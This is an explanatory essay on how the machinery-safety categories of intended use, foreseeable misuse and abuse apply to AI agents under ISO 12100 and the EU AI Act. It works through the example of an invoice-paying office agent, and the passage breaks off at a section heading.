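# Specifying the intended use and foreseeable misuse of AI agents

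## AI agents, and how machinery safety sorts the uses of a product

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, with only occasional human supervision. For example, the owner of a small building firm might give an agent access to the company's email, accounting program and bank account, and tell it to "sort out the supplier invoices". The agent searches the inbox for invoices, compares each one with the order and the delivery note, enters it in the books, writes to a supplier about a price that looks wrong, and schedules the payments. The owner may check on the agent once or twice during this work, or not until the end of the week.

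The instruction contains no rule for an invoice that arrives twice, a delivery that the foreman is disputing, or an email announcing that a supplier has changed banks. This is an open-ended task, in which the user states a goal and leaves the choice of steps to the agent. An ordinary accounting program is much easier to check in advance. Its user opens an invoice and presses "pay", and a reviewer can go through the buttons one by one to see what could go wrong.

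Four parties influence what an agent does. The model provider trains the underlying AI model and sells access to it. The agent provider builds a product on that model, connects it to mail and banking, writes its instructions and advertises it. The deployer, here the building firm, is the organisation that runs the agent under its own authority and decides which accounts it may touch. The user gives the agent its task. One party can fill several of these roles. The owner of a small firm is both deployer and user, while in a larger company the management deploys the agent and a clerk uses it. Some companies provide both the model and the agent. The suppliers have none of these roles, although they may be paid late, twice or not at all.

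If the agent pays a forged invoice, whether its provider should have prevented the payment depends on which uses and user mistakes the provider had a duty to anticipate. Makers of cranes, presses and saws face the same question, and in machinery safety they answer it by sorting uses into three categories. Intended use is the use the maker describes. Foreseeable misuse is use the maker did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can bring about. Abuse is, roughly, deliberate use to cause harm, or the deliberate removal of safeguards. The maker must design for intended use and foreseeable misuse, but may mostly leave abuse out.

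It is much less clear that this way of sorting uses works for a product whose buyers give it tasks that nobody listed in advance. EU lawmakers rewrote the machinery rules with increasingly autonomous machines in mind. Yet the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the compromise text that went to Parliament, describe such machinery as "working on defined tasks and in structured environments", and present the ability to work in unstructured places, such as construction sites, as a further refinement.

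### Guide 51, ISO 12100 and European law

The broadest statement of the method is *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for people who draft safety standards. It applies to any product, process, service or system, and it counts injury to people and damage to property or the environment as harm.

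ISO 12100 is the general standard for machinery, on which the standards for particular machines build. The draft of its next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines a machine as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. An agent that pays invoices has no moving parts and the harm it does is financial, so it falls outside the standard on both counts. ISO adds in a note that the same process can be "equally effective" for other risks, such as damage to property, and Guide 51 covers such damage outright. An agent provider can borrow the method, but the machinery texts impose no duty on a company whose product doesn't move machinery.

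In late September 2026 the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 was still current. Drafts of a revision from December 2024 and October 2025 had both failed to win approval. Voting on a third draft closed on 15 September 2026, and a week later ISO had still not issued a new edition, according to Certifico (2026), an Italian publisher of technical information. The way the standard sorts the uses of a machine is not in dispute. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a running account by a company that sells risk-assessment software, calls the revision essentially editorial. The two objections it reports from the French labour ministry concern guards on moving parts and the notion of tolerable risk. The preview of the third draft in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) defines intended use and foreseeable misuse in exactly the same words as the October 2025 draft.

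The method is also law in Europe. Annex I of the Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), requires manufacturers to have a risk assessment carried out and to take the results into account when designing the machine. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers apply only the directive until then and only the regulation from that day, as the German accident insurers explain in DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

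ISO's delay may leave the regulation without a general standard to support it. Certifico points out that the 2010 edition does not cover all the new requirements and that the EU has not harmonised it for the regulation. Harmonisation gives manufacturers a presumption that a machine built to the standard complies with the law.

An EU law in force since 27 July 2026 takes the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. The change covers AI such as a vision system that detects people near a saw, but not the invoice agent.

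### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Guide 51 defines intended use most generally, as "use in accordance with information provided with a product or system". If the supplier provides no information, the ISO/IEC definition relies on "generally understood patterns of usage", so a product still has an intended use when its supplier doesn't specify one. ISO's draft definition for machinery is "use of a machine in accordance with the information for use", and the Machinery Directive also refers to the instructions.

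The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC take a broad view of the information that determines a product's intended use in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a short guidance document for experts in standardisation. They include the label, instructions and markings, but also promotional and sales material and any training the maker provides. On this view, a brochure can widen a product's intended use beyond what its manual describes. (EU law on AI uses the term "intended purpose" for intended use.) CEN and CENELEC also recognise other expected use, meaning uses that the maker's information does not describe but that nobody would regard as misuse. For example, maintaining a medical device is part of its normal use, although its intended use is strictly medical.

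Foreseeable misuse is short for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC's Guide 51 defines as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The definition in the European Union's Machinery Directive is nearly the same, but it refers to the instructions instead of the supplier's intention. Forbidding a use in the manual therefore makes it a misuse, but if people will predictably do it anyway, the manufacturer still has to deal with it. ISO/IEC anticipate the complaint that customers never seem to use the product as they should, and respond that designers should still consider known human behaviour, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

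ISO gives designers a list of examples, under a heading that covers both unintended behaviour of the operator and foreseeable misuse:

- loss of control over the machine, above all when it is hand-held or mobile;
- a reflex when something malfunctions or an incident occurs;
- lapses of concentration, carelessness, or the effects of psychological stress;
- taking the "path of least resistance" in doing a job;
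- giving in to pressure to keep the machine running whatever happens;
- the behaviour of particular groups, such as children or disabled people;
- slips by untrained or inexperienced operators that switch off a safety function.

Few of these people have misunderstood what the machine is for. Some make a slip. Others misuse it intentionally but without malice, departing from the instructions because it is quicker or because a supervisor is waiting.

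A mobile work platform lifts a worker in a basket to a ceiling or façade. Lifting a painter and a few tins of paint within the rated load is intended use. Overloading the basket to save a second trip is foreseeable misuse, as is standing on the guardrail to reach further. Peter Reed, an engineer at a certification body for lifting equipment, discusses both kinds of misuse in Cranes & Access' *Abuse or foreseeable misuse* (2009). He assumes that an operator with two ways of doing a job will usually choose the easier or quicker one, so the manufacturer should ask whether an operator is likely to take each shortcut. Reed also suggests imagining a safety inspector who asks after an accident, "did you not expect that someone would do that sooner or later?"

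The related term "reasonably foreseeable use", common in consumer safety, causes confusion. ISO/IEC note that people in that field increasingly use it to mean intended use and foreseeable misuse together. CEN and CENELEC warn that it may or may not include misuse, depending on the field and the regulation.

### The risk assessment, step by step

Under the directive and ISO 12100, the manufacturer sets the limits of the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, evaluates them, and then reduces them. The process is iterative because a protective measure can create a new hazard. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has much the same procedure, but the drafter identifies the likely users and everyone else the product affects before turning to what the product is for.

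**Setting the limits.** The limits of a machine are the boundaries within which the manufacturer assesses it. ISO divides them into four groups:

- Use limits cover the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, together with the operating modes, the training and ability the manufacturer expects of users, and the other people whom the machine may endanger.
- Space limits include the machine's range of movement and the room that people need around it.
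- Time limits include the lifetime of the machine and its parts, and the recommended service intervals.
- Other limits include the materials it can process and the weather it can stand.

ISO distinguishes three groups of bystanders: operators of neighbouring machines, who know the hazards well; office staff, who know the site rules but not the machine; and visitors and children, who know neither. The 2025 draft adds limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train it.

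The limits set in this first step include foreseeable misuse, so every later step covers it. A manufacturer who leaves a predictable shortcut out of them will probably never estimate its risk, and so will never design against it.

**Identifying hazards.** A hazard is a potential source of harm. The designer looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, and in every task that people perform on it. Besides normal operation, ISO's list of tasks includes setting up, clearing a jam, restarting after an unplanned stop, troubleshooting and cleaning. The designer must consider the machine both when it works normally and when it malfunctions. The 2025 draft lists software errors, cybersecurity breaches and "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" among the causes of malfunction. The designer must also consider operators' behaviour,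 including the examples listed above.

**Estimating risk.** Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs. That probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once the event begins. For an overloaded work platform, the harm is death. Exposure is high because the worker is in the basket for the whole lift, and there is little anyone can do once the platform starts to tip. The remaining uncertainty is how often people overload the platform enough to tip it.

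Neither ISO/IEC nor ISO gives a formula for combining the two quantities. ISO accepts that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible, and it puts reducing risk ahead of producing precise figures. The designer still has to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even when its probability is low, and should not treat a short or empty accident record as a sign of low risk.

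The estimate must also cover the chance that users will defeat a protective measure, and their reasons. According to ISO, users may do so because the measure slows production, is hard to use or prevents them from doing a task, or because they do not recognise it or do not believe that it suits its purpose. A guard that gets in the way of the work is partly a design fault by this reasoning.

**Evaluating risk.** The manufacturer now decides whether the risk needs further reduction. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context, based on the current values of society. This is a loose standard. IBF Solutions reports that the French labour ministry has objected to the revision of ISO 12100 because it fears the new diagram of the process would let a manufacturer use tolerable risk to avoid the risk reduction that EU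 law prescribes. The EU's directive requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible", which can mean reducing a risk further even when most people would already tolerate it. The third draft of the revision kept the diagram unchanged.

**Reducing risk.** Measures come in a fixed order, which engineers call the three-step method:

1. Inherently safe design: change the machine itself so that the hazard disappears or shrinks.
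2. Safeguards: add guards, protective devices and complementary measures such as an emergency stop for what remains.
3. Information for use: warn users about the risk that is still left, and tell them what training or protective equipment they need.

The work platform illustrates all three steps. A manufacturer can build it to stay upright even with more than the rated load, and show this by calculation. Reed thinks that may be more acceptable than relying on the operator's judgement. A load-sensing system that will not lift an overloaded basket is a safeguard, and it forces the operator to make several smaller lifts. Reed sees no design solution for standing on the guardrail, so the manufacturer can only warn against it in the instructions and on a sticker on the machine.

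The order reflects experience of which measures last. A property of the machine itself is likely to go on working, whereas even good guards fail or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC and ISO therefore both rule out information as a substitute for design or safeguards. ISO also rules out training and experience as substitutes for technical measures where those are practicable, and tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of anything that depends on the user's organisation. It ranks cost as the last consideration, after the machine's safety, its ability to do its job, and its usability.

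### Where misuse ends and abuse begins

Unlike intended use and foreseeable misuse, abuse has no agreed definition. Guide 51, Annex I of the Machinery Directive and the 2025 draft of ISO 12100 do not define it. The directive requires manufacturers to design machinery to prevent "abnormal use" where it would create a risk, but the annex does not define that phrase either. The nearest thing to a definition comes from medical devices, where, according to CEN and CENELEC, the standard IEC 62366-1 defines a similar kind of misuse, which it calls abnormal use.

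ISO's 2025 draft on machinery safety excludes from the risk assessment any misuse that is "illegal or not readily predictable human behaviour", but doesn't name this category. CEN and CENELEC call it "other misuse (abuse)". They count a use as abuse if the manufacturer could not reasonably have known of it or anticipated it, or if the user is fully aware that it is unlawful. Both tests reflect a contrast between good and bad faith. Someone who misuses a product foreseeably may do so on purpose but doesn't intend to break the law, whereas an abuser sets out to do something unlawful or beyond all reasonable use. The CEN and CENELEC document is not binding, and it offers a "common understanding" rather than definitions because industries use the words differently.

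Reed, a practitioner, uses the work platform to distinguish foreseeable misuse from abuse. Abuse would be deliberately overriding the load sensor, or elaborately converting the machine for a job it was clearly never designed to do. Reed concedes that the difference "can be the subject of debate".

The override is a hard case because it can be both predictable and unlawful. A worker who bypasses the load sensor to finish a façade before the scaffolders arrive is acting under pressure to keep the machine running, which is one of the behaviours ISO lists. The same worker may know that the bypass breaks workplace safety law. The bypass is foreseeable misuse if judged by predictability, but abuse if judged by lawfulness. The 2025 draft has the same conflict, because it excludes illegal misuse from the risk assessment but requires the designer to estimate the incentive to defeat protective measures.

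The lawfulness test also has the weakness that it depends on what a particular user knew, which a designer cannot find out during design. Designers can study how tempting a bypass will be, so the more workable reading treats a bypass that makes the job easier as foreseeable misuse, whatever the user knew about the law. Abuse then covers only cases in which someone wants to do harm or rebuilds the machine into something else. Reed would draw the line elsewhere, and the standards do not settle the question.

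Security is the accepted exception to the exclusion of abuse. CEN and CENELEC say that manufacturers generally need not consider abuse, but note that some fields, including security, exist to deal with it. ISO excludes illegal misuse, then immediately requires consideration of cyber threats that could affect safety. Under the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, manufacturers should take proportionate measures against malicious third parties, but only to protect the product's safety. Manufacturers are therefore still expected to consider criminals who break into a machine's controls, even though this is as unlawful as any abuse by the owner.

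### What each category demands of the maker

The duties fall on whoever does the designing, which may be more than one company. ISO counts the manufacturer, integrator and supplier as designers, along with any user who makes a modification that matters for safety. Under a similar rule in the Council of the European Union's text, anyone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee must reassess its conformity if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and this calls for significant new protective measures. Under the same recitals, the original manufacturer should assess in advance any planned software updates and any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour as it runs with varying levels of autonomy.

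A manufacturer must first state the machine's intended use. Reed advises manufacturers to write it into the instructions and to add that any other use needs their approval. Within the stated use, people must be able to operate, adjust and maintain the machine without danger, and the manufacturer must tell them about the remaining risk. A vague statement does not help the manufacturer, because a broader intended use brings a broader duty to make the machine safe.

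To address foreseeable misuse, makers have to find out what people really do with the product from accident reports, the record of similar products and the users themselves. They must then apply the three steps in the same order as for intended use, so that a warning is acceptable only where design and safeguards cannot reasonably reduce the risk enough. Under the European Union's directive, the instructions must also, where appropriate, point out the misuses that experience has shown might occur. ISO does not regard risk reduction as adequate until the designer has considered what happens when non-professionals use a machine made for industry. Standards committees have often done part of this work in advance, so KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German occupational safety commission, urges them to cover foreseeable misuse in their standards as well as intended use.

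Manufacturers have few duties regarding abuse beyond protecting the machine's controls against attack, though the directive's undefined duty to prevent abnormal use may add others. But a manufacturer that classifies a use as abuse has to be able to defend that classification, which gets harder over time. CEN and CENELEC tell standards writers to learn from accidents and from past use of the same type of product. After a few accident reports, every manufacturer knows about a use that none could have anticipated when the machine first went on sale. Unless the user knew it was unlawful, that use is now foreseeable misuse, and manufacturers have to take it into account when designing the next model.

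## What counts as the intended use of an AI agent

The intended use of an AI agent for general office work is harder to state than that of a saw, because the provider describes the agent in many places and the descriptions may not agree. The product page may offer help with the whole business while the terms of service forbid a dozen uses, and customers may have found a use that appears in neither.

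Suppose the owner of the building firm receives forty applications for a site manager job and tells the invoice agent to "pick the best five". EU law lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use of AI, and providers of systems intended for such uses will have to meet much stricter requirements. Whether this agent's provider must meet them depends on the agent's intended use, and the fine print, the advertising and the customers' habits may each suggest a different one.

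Under EU law, the provider's descriptions of an AI agent, including advertising, determine its intended use. In the European Commission's view, a provider cannot advertise a use and then exclude it in the fine print. How customers use the agent does not by itself change the intended use, but it matters a great deal for foreseeable misuse.

### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the EU's AI Act defines "intended purpose", its term for intended use, as the use that the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of that use (European Commission, *Article 3*). The provider's intention means what it has specified in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If a company's brochure offers help with recruitment, recruitment is therefore part of the agent's intended purpose, even if the engineers meant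 it only for invoices.

The definition does not rank these materials, so a line in a brochure can count as much as a line in the manual. It also does not limit "statements" to written ones, so it seems to cover a salesperson's promises during a demonstration or a chief executive's remarks at a product launch. A customer's blog post is different because the provider did not supply it, though it presumably becomes promotional material once the provider copies it onto the product page.

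The AI Act goes a little further than the machinery definitions by including advertising in the law itself. But Article 3(12) has no counterpart to Guide 51's fallback on generally understood patterns of usage. The Act covers what people do with an AI system in a separate definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by its terms includes only uses outside the intended purpose.

According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, the concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law and may largely decide which companies bear the burden of the AI Act, because the Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because it is intended for one of the uses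 listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, deciding on credit for individuals, or marking students' work.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses that matters for office agents is in Annex III. Paying suppliers is not on it, so paying a forged invoice does not make an agent high-risk, however much money the firm loses. Acting with little supervision does not by itself make an agent high-risk either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to examine.

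The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their work history would normally be profiling.

### What the Commission's draft guidelines add

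Article 3(12) does not specify what happens when a provider describes its product in very general terms or when its materials contradict each other. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses both problems in paragraphs 10 to 14.

Paragraph 10 repeats the definition and adds that the intended purpose helps to decide whether a system is high-risk and is the standard for checking whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's functions and uses unambiguously. A provider that intends its system for many contexts should describe those contexts, so that anyone can tell whether they include a high-risk use.

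Paragraph 12 matters most for agents because it covers multi-purpose and general-purpose AI systems. The Commission treats a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk, if the provider's materials present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" but fail to limit its application consistently or to exclude high-risk uses. The Commission adds that this applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

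Under the same paragraph, a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses merely by saying so in its terms of service if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" in effect promotes those uses. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

Paragraph 12 lists a wider range of evidence than Article 3(12). Besides instructions, advertising and technical documents, the European Commission looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies. A usage policy that forbids ranking job applicants can help a provider show that it did not intend that use, but a policy that permits nearly everything can hurt the provider because it is evidence that nearly every use was intended.

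Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment itself, and the national market surveillance authorities supervise it. According to paragraph 14, deployers and others can take on a provider's obligations, for example by changing what a system is for.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission states in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They will still matter in practice. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects in its commentary *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that classifies a system differently will need a written justification.

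The guidelines are also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and the Commission published the draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy reports that the consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have adopted one by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change. Its page for the guidelines still offers only the draft, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not list a final version among the developments of late November.

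### Three advertisements for the same agent

Three invented advertisements for the invoice agent show how the rule would work. In each case, the software is the same and the owner of the building firm asks it to pick the five best applicants.

- **Narrow:** "Matches supplier invoices with your orders and prepares the payments for you to approve."
- **Broad:** "A new colleague for all your office work. Just say what you need."
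- **Broad with exclusions:** the same slogan as the broad advertisement, with a clause in the terms of service that bars recruitment, credit scoring and all other high-risk uses under the AI Act.

Under the narrow advertisement, choosing applicants is outside the intended use, even if the agent would do it well. But the provider has to keep its other material equally narrow. If its sales staff tell visitors at a trade fair that the agent also sorts job applications, that is a statement by the provider, and it widens the intended use.

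The broad advertisement covers the request to choose whom to interview, because this is office work, the agent can do it, and a small firm would foreseeably ask. Since nothing in the provider's materials limits the advertised use, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. The classification applies to the whole agent, so the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements even if nine in ten customers use it only for invoices.

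The third advertisement is less clear. If the product page also shows a personnel manager sorting CVs, or the agent comes with a ready-made template called "screen applicants", the exclusion fails under paragraph 12. It probably also fails if the provider never mentions recruitment outside the terms of service, but this case is harder because the provider could argue that a general slogan does not promote recruitment in particular. However, "all your office work" contradicts the exclusion, and a customer who has read only the slogan has no reason to suspect any limits. The Commission also wants limits to appear in all the materials.

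To make the limit work, the provider would have to state it next to the slogan, repeat it in the instructions, and drop every example that involves choosing between people. It could also build the agent to decline such requests. Paragraph 12 calls only for consistent descriptions, but a refusal is good evidence that the provider means what it has written. Unlike a sentence on a web page, a refusal also reaches the owner when they make the request.

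A successful exclusion has a much larger effect under the AI Act than in machinery law. A crane maker that forbids a predictable use moves it from intended use to foreseeable misuse, but still has to design for it. The AI Act requires a provider to assess foreseeable misuse only if the system is high-risk. If the exclusion keeps the agent out of the high-risk class, the provider doesn't have to assess misuse or meet the other high-risk requirements, even though the owner of the building firm may be just as likely to hand over the applications.

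### When a deployer changes the purpose

If the provider has excluded recruitment from the agent's intended use, a firm that uses it for recruitment may become responsible instead. Under the amended text of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

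The advertisement therefore determines who has to meet the provider's obligations for a high-risk system. Under the broad advertisement, the agent is high-risk from the start. The owner who asks for a shortlist is using it as the provider intended and remains an ordinary deployer. Under the narrow advertisement, the same request may make a building firm with a dozen employees the provider of a high-risk AI system. The firm would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

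Article 25 sets no threshold for when a purpose has changed. A user can give an agent a new purpose by typing one sentence, without the cutting and welding needed to convert a crane. It would be sensible to treat a single odd request as misuse, and the purpose as changed only when a firm adopts the agent as its regular way of choosing staff, but Article 25 does not make that distinction. The Commission mentions in the draft guidelines that it is preparing separate guidance on Article 25, which will cover when each of the three situations arises.

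Once a deployer has become the provider, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it has to cooperate. The 2026 amendment lists what this includes:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

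The amendment also makes breaches of this duty subject to the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has made clear that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion therefore keeps the agent out of the high-risk class and spares the provider from handing over its documents. The building firm would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them. A firm that understood this would not use the agent for recruitment, which may be what lawmakers wanted, but a busy owner is unlikely to have studied Article 25.

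Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components, specifying the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The amended wording names AI models among these components. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. So if the invoice agent is high-risk, its provider needs such an agreement with the model provider.

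CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that actual supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the EU AI Act. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between the companies that build the basic model, those that fine-tune it, those that integrate it into a product, and deployers. Each company in the chain may publish its own claims about what the AI can do, but under Article 3(12) only the claims of the system's provider count towards its intended purpose. A model provider's claim about recruitment therefore does not by itself widen the purpose of another company's invoice agent, though it may if the agent's provider repeats it.

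### When the high-risk duties begin

For now, the owner's request triggers none of the high-risk duties. They were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products that need an outside safety assessment from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by the lack of standards and of national authorities to supervise the rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. IAPP also reports that the late guidelines helped the amendment pass faster, and that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

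Many agents already on sale may remain exempt from the duties for longer. A system that reaches the market before the new dates comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The date that counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the Commission will have to correct in the final version. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

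This grace period fits machines better than agents. A press stays much the same for twenty years, while an agent provider may replace the underlying model several times a year. The amendment does not settle whether a new model is a significant change in design. It is also unclear what happens if a provider changes only the advertising. An agent sold in 2027 for handling invoices could be advertised in 2028 for all office work, which would add recruitment to its intended purpose without changing its design.

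### Is a capability a promise?

Providers can object that an agent's ability to do a task does not mean they offer it for that task. An agent that can operate a web browser could mark essays or assess a loan application, even if its provider never suggested either. If foreseeable capabilities count as intended uses, every general agent will be classified as high-risk.

The wording of the Act gives this objection some support. Article 3(12) refers to uses the provider has specified and doesn't mention what a system can do. Lawmakers wrote capability into the Act where they wanted it to count. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. If the provider has no adequate safeguards, it also covers systems whose design or capabilities make such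 images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The amendment has a similar rule for products. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is normally not a safety component, but it becomes one if its failure would endanger health and safety. Because Article 3(12) contains no such test, a court could conclude that it excludes unadvertised capabilities.

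Most of paragraph 12 would still hold under that reading, because it starts from how the provider presents the product. The paragraph is unlikely to cause problems for a provider that consistently sells a very capable agent only for invoices. But a broad description covers uses it doesn't name. A shop that sells a ladder for "any job around the house" has offered it for cleaning the gutters, even if nobody mentioned them.

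The claim that an agent does "all your office work" is much harder to dismiss as sales talk than the claim that a saw "cuts anything". Buyers know roughly what saws cut, so they don't take the saw claim literally. But an agent's provider is selling the freedom to hand over tasks that nobody listed in advance, and a customer who does so is using the agent as advertised.

Accepting this makes the machinery division between intended use and misuse awkward to apply. If all office work is the intended use, hardly any office task can be a misuse. Foreseeable misuse is then limited to how people use the agent, such as confirming payments without reading them. The provider must also assess the agent for an intended use that it cannot list. A broad advertisement settles who is responsible, but it gives risk assessors very little to work from.

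### Would exclusions remove useful products?

Another objection is that providers will protect themselves by excluding every high-risk use, depriving customers of valuable tools. A small firm without a personnel department might gain more from help with job applications than a large company would. If all the general agents refuse such work, the firm must buy a specialised product or go back to reading the applications itself.

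A provider can keep recruitment within the intended use and meet the requirements for it, while excluding credit scoring and exam marking. Other companies can build recruitment agents on the same model and take on the duties themselves. The Commission also asks for concrete limits, which is a reason to keep them narrow. A limit such as "does not rank or reject job applicants" would still let the agent collect applications in a folder and arrange interviews with the people the owner has chosen, which a ban on "all HR tasks" would needlessly block.

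The objection is strongest where a deployer is willing to take responsibility but can't. A firm can in theory become the provider by changing the agent's purpose, but few small firms could produce the required documentation, especially when the original provider has excluded the use and owes them no help. For these firms, the exclusion works much like a ban. This is a drawback, but it seems preferable to letting a provider advertise an agent for all office work and leave the customer with the duties for the riskiest part.

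### Claims and actual use in US medical-device law

Like the EU, the United States treats advertising as evidence of what a product is for. The Food and Drug Administration's rule on medical devices (21 CFR 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The agency can infer that intent from labelling claims, advertising, and oral or written statements by the company or its representatives. As under the AI Act, a manufacturer cannot avoid regulation by keeping a medical claim off the label while its sales staff make it to doctors.

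The American rule allows more kinds of evidence than Article 3(12), including the device's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the device for something the company has never advertised. Since 2021, however, the rule has specified that the agency will not infer a new intended use for a device already lawfully on the market solely from the company's knowledge that health care providers are using it that way.

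Agent providers may face this question more often than device makers, because many can see in their records what customers ask their agents to do. Suppose the provider of the narrowly advertised invoice agent discovers that a fifth of its customers also use it to sort job applications. By analogy with the American rule, that knowledge alone would not make recruitment an intended use. Article 3(12) leads to the same result, since the provider has not offered the agent for recruitment anywhere. The result would change if the provider published tips on sorting applications or told its sales staff to mention how popular this use had become.

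## Predictable misuse by ordinary users

Most people who misuse an AI agent mean no harm. For example, the owner of a building firm gives an invoice agent full control of the bank account because that is the quickest way through the setup page. The owner later approves forty requests without reading them, then leaves the agent running unattended during a visit to a building site. The provider could have predicted all of this, even though it may have advised against it.

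### How the AI Act defines foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other software, including other AI.

The intended purpose includes the provider's conditions of use, so an owner can misuse the invoice agent even when giving it the work it is meant for. If the instructions require a person to check every payment above €5,000, letting the agent pay €20,000 unchecked is misuse. Such conditions matter most for an agent sold for "all your office work". If its provider sets no conditions, there is hardly any misuse to assess, but the provider gains little because the unchecked payment then counts as intended use.

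The machinery definitions cover only human behaviour. The AI Act also covers interaction with other systems, which matters for agents because they constantly deal with software their provider did not build. Suppose a supplier's agent emails a payment reminder every hour until somebody answers, and the invoice agent books each reminder as a new invoice. Nobody at either firm has been careless, but the invoice agent's provider could have foreseen that the agent would get mail from other agents.

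### What Articles 9 and 13 require

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. Many providers can therefore treat the two articles as a voluntary model.

Article 9 requires a continuing process of risk management. The provider must:

- identify the known and foreseeable risks of the system in its intended use;
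- estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and under foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate any other risks that show up in data gathered after the launch;
- adopt measures against the risks.

The clause on measures refers back to the risks of intended use, and only the clause on evaluation mentions misuse, so a provider could argue that it has to estimate the risks of misuse but not reduce them. A later paragraph of Article 9 suggests otherwise. It requires providers to reduce the risks they have identified and evaluated through design as far as technically feasible, then to control what remains, and then to inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. This is close to the three-step method for machinery, and it would be odd to exclude risks that the provider has just had to evaluate. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, also reads the Act as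 requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and to take measures that reflect the state of the art. Under Recital 65, however, providers need not give the AI additional training specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks. The instructions are for the deployer, so in a larger company the clerk who clicks "approve" all day may never see them.

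Both duties concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the invoice agent is high-risk because its provider also offers it for recruitment, the provider must consider how a careless owner could harm job applicants. Article 9 does not require the provider to consider that the same owner could lose money by approving a forged invoice.

### How often people bypass guards on machines

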